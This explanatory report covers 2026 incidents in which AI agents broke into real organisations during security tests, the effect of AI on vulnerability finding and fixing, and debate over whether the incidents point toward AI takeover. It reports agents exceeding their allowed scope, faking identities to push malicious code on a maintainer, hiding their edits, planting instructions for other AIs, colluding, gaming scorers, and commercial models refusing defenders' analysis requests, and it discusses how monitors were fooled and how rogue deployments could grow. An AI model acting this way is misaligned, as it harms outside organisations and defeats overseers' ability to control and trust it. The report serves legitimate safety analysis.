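Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during an Irregular exercise. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, one of the companies had the same name as the fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password to its service. It entered the other two companies' systems with login details already exposed online. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model thought the sites were part of the test and that it stopped in all three cases. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly took no information.

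Irregular, Google's supplier, told Google about the case in late July, about two months after Gemini entered the systems. The public learned of it only on 18 September, from The Wall Street Journal. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's position that it did not need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. The checks worked only in the sense that Gemini went no further after entering the systems.

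Three good outcomes are also a small sample, since a model that stopped only half the time would still stop three times in a row in one case out of eight.

Meta has also disclosed an incident. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, identifies the model as Muse Spark, and Meta says the model neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced attack. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular was also running Meta's tests, and that it regards Google's case as the "same issue" it had already reported. Because the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases share a supplier, they are weaker evidence about isolation than three unconnected failures would be. They are still separate evidence about how different models behave once isolation has failed.

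### The case at the AI Security Institute

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models on two cyber ranges. On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in ten runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

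Most of the 19 belonged to one campaign, in which a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant for other AI systems.

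The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this incident its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence of real harm but noted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

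AISI's mistakes partly explain this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. Their behaviour was worse than Claude's in Anthropic's four incidents in one respect, because Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide what it had done.

In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It then ran replays, which it published in October. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test and that its actions could cause harm. It often acknowledged the risk first. In the PyPI replays, telling the model outright that a server was real had been enough to stop the upload, so an explicit warning stops this model only in some situations.

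### Was Mythos 5 an exception?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. When Anthropic replayed the worst run from one point in its record, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%.

Tests in simulated settings found similar behaviour. Anthropic built hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%, and the older models in 12% to 39%. The test software was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the comparison between models is more informative than the percentages themselves.

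Part of the explanation is a choice Anthropic made during training. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises in which the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure, and another version without them. It released the second version, which staff found much more pleasant to use and which scored only slightly worse on safety. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a copy with more of these exercises and rated both models from 1 to 10 on how readily they explained away inconvenient evidence, with lower scores being better. The retrained copy averaged 2.8 and the released model 4.1.

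If the newer models do better because of their training, developers can probably keep improving them. But the newer models may instead be better at noticing that they are being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's simulations cannot settle the question, because whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had first correctly stated that its surroundings were simulated. The simulations therefore cannot show what either model would do if it were sure that its target was real.

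### Which agents stopped?

| Case | Who ran the test | Safeguards | Internet access intended? | Did the agent know the target was real? | Did it stop? | Who noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Anthropic, with Irregular | Off | No | Yes, but it assumed it had permission | No | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Mythos 5, PyPI | Anthropic, with Irregular | Off | No | It saw the signs and explained them away | No | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic found the cause in July |
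| Research model | Anthropic, with Irregular | Off | No | Only near the end | Yes, after recognising the company | Anthropic, in July |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, with Irregular | Off | No | It hardly considered the question | No; it had tried to quit and could not | Anthropic, in August |
| Gemini, three companies | Irregular, for Google | Unclear | No | Not at first, by Google's account | Yes, by Google's account | Irregular, which told Google in July |
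| Mythos 5, open-source project | AISI | Off | Yes | Unclear; it often acknowledged the risk | No; AISI ended the run | AISI's security team, during the test |

Agents did not reliably stop when they knew a target was real. Opus 4.7 knew and carried on because it thought the company had agreed to take part. According to their makers, the agents that stopped had concluded that the target was outside the exercise. Operators can therefore give agents a clear list of permitted systems, which is much easier to write than a convincing proof that a website is real.

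Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July announcement had not detected the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third.

### How often does this happen?

| Runs | Affected | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July review | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,501 |
| Anthropic, September scan | 7 | about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 | 8.2% |
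| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 | 35 | 2.9% |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 | 44 | 0% |

AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times the rate from Anthropic's July review. Combining the two gives 16 affected runs out of 141,128, or 0.011%. This matches neither organisation's rate and is low only because Anthropic counted so many runs.

Most of those runs gave the model little occasion to misbehave. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, including those in which it had a working target and no reason to look elsewhere. If, for illustration, only 100 of the 141,006 runs combined an open connection with a target the model could not reach or beat, the rate among those would be 6%, close to AISI's. The rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The September scan found one more affected run, but because it also covered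 training exercises and many tests unrelated to hacking, the rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000.

The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted successful break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any action outside the test's scope. The most serious attempts in AISI's count failed.

The runs are also not independent of one another. Four of Anthropic's seven runs come from the same exercise and hit the same company. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Ten affected runs may therefore represent fewer than ten separate decisions to go out of bounds.

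Mythos 5's nine out of 43 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 36%, and that range applies only to that challenge with the internet open and the filters off. GPT-5.6 Sol's single case is consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.1% to 15%. For Gemini, the published accounts report three companies but not the number of runs, so no rate can be calculated. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no agent hacking outsiders.

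### When nobody had set a hacking task

In every case described so far, someone had told the model to break into something. A model that then breaks into the wrong target has made a terrible mistake, but it was told to break in somewhere. It would be stranger for a model to break in without being told to, in order to finish an ordinary task, and some agents have done something closer to that.

Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki while working on a web research task, and that the incident involved about 18,000 posts. According to CNA, the agents also hijacked many other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident until Reuters reported it in early September.

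A month later, *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) reported apparent hacking attempts on the US Department of Education and on Library and Archives Canada. The agents seem to have been trying to get public data, and researchers linked some of them to OpenAI. The attribution is tentative because a website's owner sees only the incoming requests and has to infer what sent them and why.

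These cases matter because the agents had not been told to hack. People commonly use agents to collect information from websites, and a company that never runs a hacking test may do so too. Better isolation of hacking tests would not have prevented these break-ins, since an agent has to be online to do web research.

Anthropic's simulations suggest that agents' tendency to cross boundaries is not limited to hacking exercises. The company deliberately gave its models jobs in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that the differences come mainly from reward hacking learned in training, but has not confirmed this. The share of real jobs that put an agent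 in the same position is unknown, so the simulations can be used to rank the models but not to predict how many websites their agents will attack.

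## Are cyber-defenders losing to AI?

An AI model that can find a way into a computer system can also help the system's owner find and close it. Companies have used the same models for both attack and defense, and specialists disagree about which side is gaining more. Vincent Strubel, head of France's cybersecurity agency, warned in March that defenders were losing the battle over vulnerabilities, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, thinks the best models are more likely to help defenders.

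### One way in, one fix for everyone

An intruder needs only one way in, while the people defending a network have to protect every machine, password and program on it. But when a software maker fixes a flaw, it can send the fix to all its customers, and intruders can no longer use that flaw against anyone who installs it, however long they spent learning to exploit it.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe examine how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both invest more. In their simple model of attacks through software flaws, increased investment by both sides favors the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

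A cruder sum than theirs shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. A flaw is dangerous if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one way in is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance of finding each flaw | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
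|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

If attackers and defenders both go from finding 10% of vulnerabilities to finding 50%, attackers benefit, because defenders still miss half of what attackers find. At 99%, defenders miss almost nothing. If AI makes searching easy for both sides, defenders should fare worst partway through this improvement and do well after that.

The calculation assumes that defenders fix everything they find and that everybody installs the fixes. If both sides find all ten flaws but a typical organisation installs only 60% of the fixes, four flaws stay open there and the attacker knows all of them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result holds only if companies invest in defence. New flaws also keep appearing, so defenders would have to fix them faster than programmers and their AI assistants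 create them. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) points out that AI assistants now write throwaway applications whose flaws never reach a public register.

### What AI has done for defenders

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final of this AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. The systems found 54 and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes per repair on average, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Each successful task cost about $152. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15 (DARPA, 2024).

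The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they repaired 11 of the 12 in programs written in Java and none of the six in C, an older language used for much of the world's basic software. Still, across the contest, the systems repaired four out of five planted flaws they found.

Software makers have since begun searching their own products on a much larger scale. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 163 new vulnerabilities in April 2026, 621 in July and 1,415 in October, according to ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026). October's total exceeded the 1,261 fixes in all of 2020, which had been Microsoft's record year, and the company credits language models for the volume. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that attackers were already exploiting only one of October's flaws. One July update to Google's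 Chrome browser fixed 433 flaws, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google's own staff and tools had found 401 of the 433, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026).

These numbers are good news if defenders are using up a limited stock of old flaws, but less so if the stock is very large, since attackers can search it too. A falling count would suggest that the stock was running low. Microsoft's November update was smaller than October's but still fixed more than a thousand flaws, and a one-month drop is weak evidence of a trend.

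In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for vulnerabilities. By late May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

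Some of Glasswing's results are open to inspection. For flaws in open-source software, which anyone may read and use, Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard. Its figures for 2 November show how few findings have got as far as a repair:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
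| Reported to maintainers, with or without a check | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

A lower figure has had more attention. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports Garrity's count of 217 flaws marked as fixed, against another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the difference. Garrity counted entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Depending on the count, maintainers have repaired only 4% to 12% of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them.

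The share of reported flaws that have been repaired is rising, but so is the backlog. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws, of which 97 (6%) had been repaired (Openwall, 2026). Over the next 164 days Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. At that pace maintainers would need nearly four years to repair the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more.

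Many of those 4,458 may not be real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, said 19 of Anthropic's 34 reports on his program were not vulnerabilities. Six were minor and nine were still pending, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in a sceptical headline. Its count also cannot include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix privately in their own products.

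People are the slow part of this process. Anthropic describes independent human checking as the step that limits its reports, and maintainers then have to check again. A wrong repair can break the program for everyone who uses it, so someone has to be confident in it, however quickly a machine wrote it. Companies often test repairs too before installing them. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch in September because its regular updates had broken things.

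The contest's 45 minutes is therefore a poor guide to ordinary practice. Customers of the security company Synack took an average of 38 days to deal with a known vulnerability in 2025, down from 63 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Some equipment never gets fixed. Saboteurs knocked out the refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets, and the compromised devices included a controller whose maker had stopped issuing fixes in March. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in that controller, and the first attempt to exploit one came an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the American government's database.

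### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

By the afternoon of 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025, as Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, notes. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed steady, according to Clubic. People often take the steady share as reassurance, but a steady share of a doubled total is a doubled number:

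- 2025: 0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 670 exploited flaws
- 2026, up to mid-November: 0.014 × 100,222 ≈ 1,400 exploited flaws

That is a rise from fewer than two a day to more than four. It fits VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws, which had grown by 1,363 during the year. Because attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, a security team that could tell which ones they will use could postpone about 70 of every 71 fixes. In June the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, dropped its fixed deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers already exploit and with machines that face the internet.

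Other counts show a smaller rise or none. Google, which counts far fewer cases, recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The monthly rate therefore rose by about two thirds. The American government's list of exploited flaws showed no rise by July. None of these counts measures damage, because each flaw counts once no matter how many attackers use it or how many companies they attack.

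Much of the reassuring evidence dates from the first half of the year. VulnCheck listed nearly 500 newly exploited flaws up to the end of June, about 80 a month. If its November total counts flaws the same way, it has since added about 190 a month. Google also counted 22 zero-days exploited in August, twice the monthly average for the year so far, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

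Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Recorded Future, another security company, puts the average at 24 hours, down from 72. The two firms are clearly measuring different things, but both found a large drop.

Publishing a fix protects those who install it promptly but puts everyone else in more danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Google thinks most of the growth in exploitation comes from flaws that were already public, and that AI may be helping attackers study the announcements and fixes. Based on VulnCheck's median, an organisation that took 38 days to install a fix would still be ahead of most first attacks. It would be too late for the 23% of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication.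 That share was down from 29% in 2025, which suggests that attackers' gains so far come mostly from defenders' slowness and less from secret discoveries.

### People who attack with AI

Most of the attackers in these counts are people, and many of them now use AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. The group got round Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down, such as reporting login details that didn't work.

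Since then, people have done a smaller share of the work. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the company identified an attacker who had prepared a zero-day attack that it believes AI helped to develop. Google may have stopped the attack by finding the flaw first. In November 2026, Google described what it called the first observed attack in which an AI system found and exploited vulnerabilities without human intervention. According to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026), the system ran on a server its operator had left exposed. Several AI models worked together to find flaws, build attacks and launch them, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

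These reports use "autonomous" in two senses. In Google's case, nobody had to approve each step the system took, but a person had built it, paid for the computers and pointed it at websites they wanted to enter. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody had chosen the target. The espionage campaign and Google's case are therefore evidence that AI systems can carry out attacks, but hardly evidence that they tend to start them on their own.

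It matters less to the victim whether a person directed an attack or a model attacked unprompted, and many of the same defences work in both cases. But the difference matters a great deal for prevention. Police can arrest an operator, and governments can threaten a state that sponsors one. Better training could make a model less likely to attack unprompted, but it does little against someone who deliberately picks a model that will do as they ask. The operator in Google's case ran the models on their own computers, so no AI company could watch for misuse or close the account.

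### When the defenders' tools refused

AI safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's responders asked commercial AI models to help analyse the July break-in, the models refused, so the responders used an open-weight model instead.

The refusal is understandable. To work out what an intruder did, a responder has to show a model the intruder's commands and programs and ask what they do, and a criminal who wants to copy the attack could send nearly the same request. The spies of 2025 had exploited this resemblance by posing as defenders. A filter that checks only the text can't reliably tell defenders from attackers, so making it stricter turns away more defenders and making it looser lets in more attackers.

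An open-weight model also helps in an emergency because responders can run it on their own computers, without sending the stolen passwords in their logs to outside companies. But defenders who have to rely on open-weight models are using tools some months behind the best, while the attackers may have something better, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

AI companies are trying to solve this by checking who the customer is. Glasswing works that way. In August Anthropic also began offering scans by Claude Mythos 5 to business customers, who receive the model's findings but can't instruct it directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This helps a company looking for flaws in its own code more than one dealing with an intruder in its network. It also favours organisations that are big enough for an AI company to approve, or rich enough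 to pay. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security work, which should help some of the others.

### Which defences held in 2026?

The incidents of the year put several ordinary defences under real pressure. None of them held every time:

| Defence | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A maintainer refused the harmful code that Mythos 5 proposed during AISI's test | OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alarm to a hacking test in June and advised letting it run |
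| Least access (giving each program and login only what it needs) | One stolen Hugging Face credential opened a single server and nothing else | Other Hugging Face machines held credentials that opened much of the network |
| Monitoring | AISI's security team noticed odd traffic and ended every run within about an hour | Two organisations that Claude had entered did not know until Anthropic told them |
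| Isolation of tests | Companies rarely report a test in which nothing got out | Agents left OpenAI's sandboxes through a shared server, and a configuration mistake gave Claude and Gemini the internet |
| Instructions to the agent | An explicit ban stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in replays | OpenAI's agents ignored the rule to use only the intended flaw |

Human review worked best when a person had to approve an action before it happened. The harmful code could not enter the open-source project without the maintainer's approval, so the agent's speed and invented identities did not help it. Review after the event worked less well, as OpenAI's handling of its alarms showed.

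Least access has a similar strength, but it depends on tedious work, and an agent needs only one login that somebody forgot to restrict. Monitoring limited the damage at AISI because people were watching for unusual data and had the authority to stop the test. Anthropic's monitor, which also read Mythos 5's reasoning, was much easier to mislead.

Review by open-source maintainers, the defence that did best, is the one that AI is weakening fastest. The maintainers who decide what enters the software also receive thousands of AI-written reports about its flaws. Stenberg closed curl's reward scheme for bug reports in January because such reports were overwhelming the team. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which leaves the team more time for serious ones but lets attackers read the rest. A maintainer with hundreds of reports to read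 will have less time to look closely at a stranger's helpful-looking code.

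## Do the break-ins show that AI systems would take control and ignore human rules?

Cyber-defenders could keep losing ground to AI for years without any AI system taking control. An intruder who gets into a company's servers controls some computers until somebody notices. To take over, AI systems would also have to keep their access hidden, get money and computing power, act in the physical world, and keep operating while people tried to stop them. The break-ins of 2026 show only that agents can take the first step, breaking in, and sometimes do so without orders.

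### From one server to lasting control

A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. In early 2026, METR examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months. The exercise was voluntary, and a company that disliked its results could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

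In July, OpenAI's agents were persistent but not stealthy. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, interviewer Dwarkesh Patel quotes Hugging Face's finding that the intruders had built a fleet of self-restarting programs on 11 machines. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. But the agents that took over part of OpenAI's own network on 19 July were so noisy that they set off an alarm, and OpenAI began stopping them the same day.

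Better monitoring would make it harder for a misbehaving model to hide. A METR researcher played the part of such a model inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A model's chain of thought is the equivalent of those notes, and METR found that the most advanced models needed it for hard tasks. Companies would lose much of this protection if future models could plan without writing their reasoning down.

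Rogue agents would also need computers to run on. The July agents had fixed budgets, and in the days that METR and Redwood studied, they lacked permission to start new agents. Cotra thinks that if one of them had found an easy way to start new agents, it would have told the others, and they would probably have started a rogue deployment. An AI company is a good place for a rogue deployment because an agent with an employee's login could use computing power that the company had already bought. Agents outside the company could run an open-weight model on hacked machines without having to steal their own weights. Money has played little part so far, though Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency during one break-in, only to pay for a phone number.

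None of the break-ins tested whether AI systems could act in the physical world. Cotra expects people to give them the means to do so, because countries will need AI strategists, drones and robots to stay competitive. Patel thinks that could take until the 2030s or 2040s. Gaining physical power therefore depends on people gradually and lawfully delegating it to AI systems, which governments could still refuse to do. Such delegation could also disempower people without any break-in.

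In 2026, people who noticed agents at work and tried to stop them succeeded. Wijk and colleagues found that after Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents decided to wait for access to return. One told the others that its route no longer worked. But the response was slow to start, because OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its own agents were responsible. Patel fears that once rogue agents had spread widely, trying to slow AI development would be like clearing Florida of mosquitoes.

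A company that reliably caught small rogue deployments would close this route to takeover early.

### Why Cotra thinks the incident was over halfway

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, reached a much more alarming conclusion. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her view that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which would begin with agents taking over the AI company. She bases this mainly on how much the agents' motives had changed since the reward hacks about six months earlier.

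Their aims had become longer-term. A typical reward hack used to take minutes, and the most ambitious cases METR had described by the spring took hours. In one, a model accidentally crashed the service that supplied its tasks and tried to hack into METR's systems to restart it. The July agents worked on their schemes for days, and some of the schemes would have taken weeks to finish.

The agents also gained access that their tasks did not require, which Cotra sees as a sign of instrumental convergence. If agents collect whatever is useful, people cannot predict where those agents will go by looking at the task.

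The agents also took risks for one another. Some set up scripts to send the others details of the scoring program after their own runs ended, although a mistake could make the agents sending them fail. The agent that first proposed this prepared a bolder version for the end of its own run but dropped it. It estimated that the group was already more than 90% sure of what the experiment would show, and that the risk to its own score was above 10%. Patel suggests that rewarding agents as a group during training could explain such cooperation.

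Finally, they tried to falsify their records. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators had showed a clear interest in doing so. They wanted to fool an automated scorer and hardly thought about people. Cotra finds this only slightly reassuring, because the agents got the idea from a paper describing an automated check. She thinks they would probably have tried to fool human reviewers if the paper had described those instead. They might, for example, have read the staff's messages to find out whether anyone had noticed them. This is conjecture, and nobody can test it on the main model because OpenAI has shut it down.

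Patel used to think that an AI conspiracy would collapse as soon as one member told a human. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and the investigators found none that tried to. If each had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of complete silence would have been

0.99^1200 ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. So either the chance was far below 1%, or the agents' choices were linked. Both are plausible, because most of the agents ran on the same model with similar instructions, and they read one another's messages. A few considered telling someone but saw no easy way to do it, which suggests a cheap experiment: give agents a way to report, and count how many use it.

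In late August 2026, Cotra predicted that by late February 2027 the best agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. The deployment could recruit newer models, weaken monitoring and influence later training while the company handed over more of its work to AI. Her date applies only to setting up the deployment, which would be the first stage of a takeover.

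"More than 50%" is a judgement of how far things have gone, not a probability or a share of the time remaining, and it depends on what one measures. The July agents completed the first of the five steps from break-in to takeover and part of the second. On motives, which sceptics had doubted most, they went much further. Someone who assumes that capability will keep rising has reason to care more about the motives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the recent incidents at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 2 is the midpoint, but the scale is for warning signs, so the rating does not confirm her estimate.

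Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack "a warning shot". Cotra thinks it may be the clearest one people ever get, because later agents may hide from investigators. If she is right, a lack of reported break-ins in 2027 would be little evidence that agents were behaving well, because they could also be hiding.

### A broken test and an open door

The incidents also have a less dramatic explanation. Testers switched off safeguards, gave agents tasks they could not complete, and left them a route to the internet, and the agents were trying to score well. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, and OpenAI found that the ordinary instructions and software in its products could make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer.

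AISI's incident followed the same pattern. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the open internet or deceive people. AISI had no system built to monitor the test as it ran. It thinks the near-impossible task may have made the agents more "creative".

METR's findings from the spring fit this explanation. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The July agents gathered far more access than any agents METR had described, but they did it to pass a test.

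Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, warned people worried about misalignment not to claim too much. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that he suspected OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, meaning training to behave as their makers intend. If so, the incident could not show that such training fails. The post notes that this was a guess, since OpenAI had said only that its hacking filters were off. A lack of alignment training would also explain little about GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that took part in the attack. Shlegeris also said he would not be very surprised if deployed models did similar things.

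Faulty containment should be fixed, but it explains only how the agents got out, not why they then attacked a company. The hacking exercise doesn't fully explain their behavior either. Cotra points to an OpenAI biology task in which an agent also broke out of its sandbox and cheated when a tool it needed was missing or broken. She therefore thinks impossible tasks matter more than hacking ones.

It is only partly reassuring that the agents were just trying to get a good score. Patel asked why they would try to do well on a test, since a test, unlike training, does not change the model. Cotra answered that a model that tried hard only in training would be useless to customers, so developers would keep training until they had one that tried hard everywhere. A habit of getting past obstacles by any means could therefore carry over from training into ordinary work.

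The economist Tyler Cowen took some reassurance from how little harm the break-in did. Astral Codex Ten compared this to a patient who learns that he has cancer and relaxes because his first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison is fair about capability, which is rising, but less so about motives, because training can shape an AI's motives and has no effect on a tumour's growth.

### How far should the incidents change anyone's mind?

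Two explanations are now in competition. On the first, AI systems override rules whenever it pays. On the second, they cheat on graded tasks when their safeguards are off. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the first explanation makes incidents like those of 2026 90% likely, and the second makes them 80% likely. By Bayes' rule, seeing such an incident multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by

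0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125

Someone who began by giving the first explanation a 20% chance and the second 80% would raise the first to 22% after the incident. The change is small because both explanations led people to expect such incidents. Five independent incidents would raise it only to 31%, and the 2026 incidents were not independent, because they shared models, suppliers and kinds of test.

Other observations would separate the two much better:

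- Agents break rules during ordinary work that nobody scores, with safeguards on.
- They carry on after a clear prohibition when it pays to do so.
- They keep their access, or use it for something else, once the task is over.
- They hide from people as well as from automated scorers.
- They act to protect their aims from future training.

Suppose one of these is 90% likely under the first explanation and 10% likely under the second. Seeing it would multiply the odds of the first explanation by nine, raising its probability from 20% to 69%. Nineteen independent incidents of the ambiguous kind would raise it about as much.

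The evidence on prohibitions and access is mixed. An explicit ban stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in every replay, but Mythos 5 carried on after researchers told it that its target was a real, uninvolved person. PHASEONE[big], the agent that coordinated much of the July work, appeared to stop pursuing Hugging Face once the company's systems seemed useless for its task, which counts against a general drive to gain control. Mythos 5 also tried to hide its behavior during AISI's test, editing its earlier activity after a member of the public challenged it. Its safeguards were off, but the people it tried to mislead were not scoring it.

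### Agents that broke rules while looking things up

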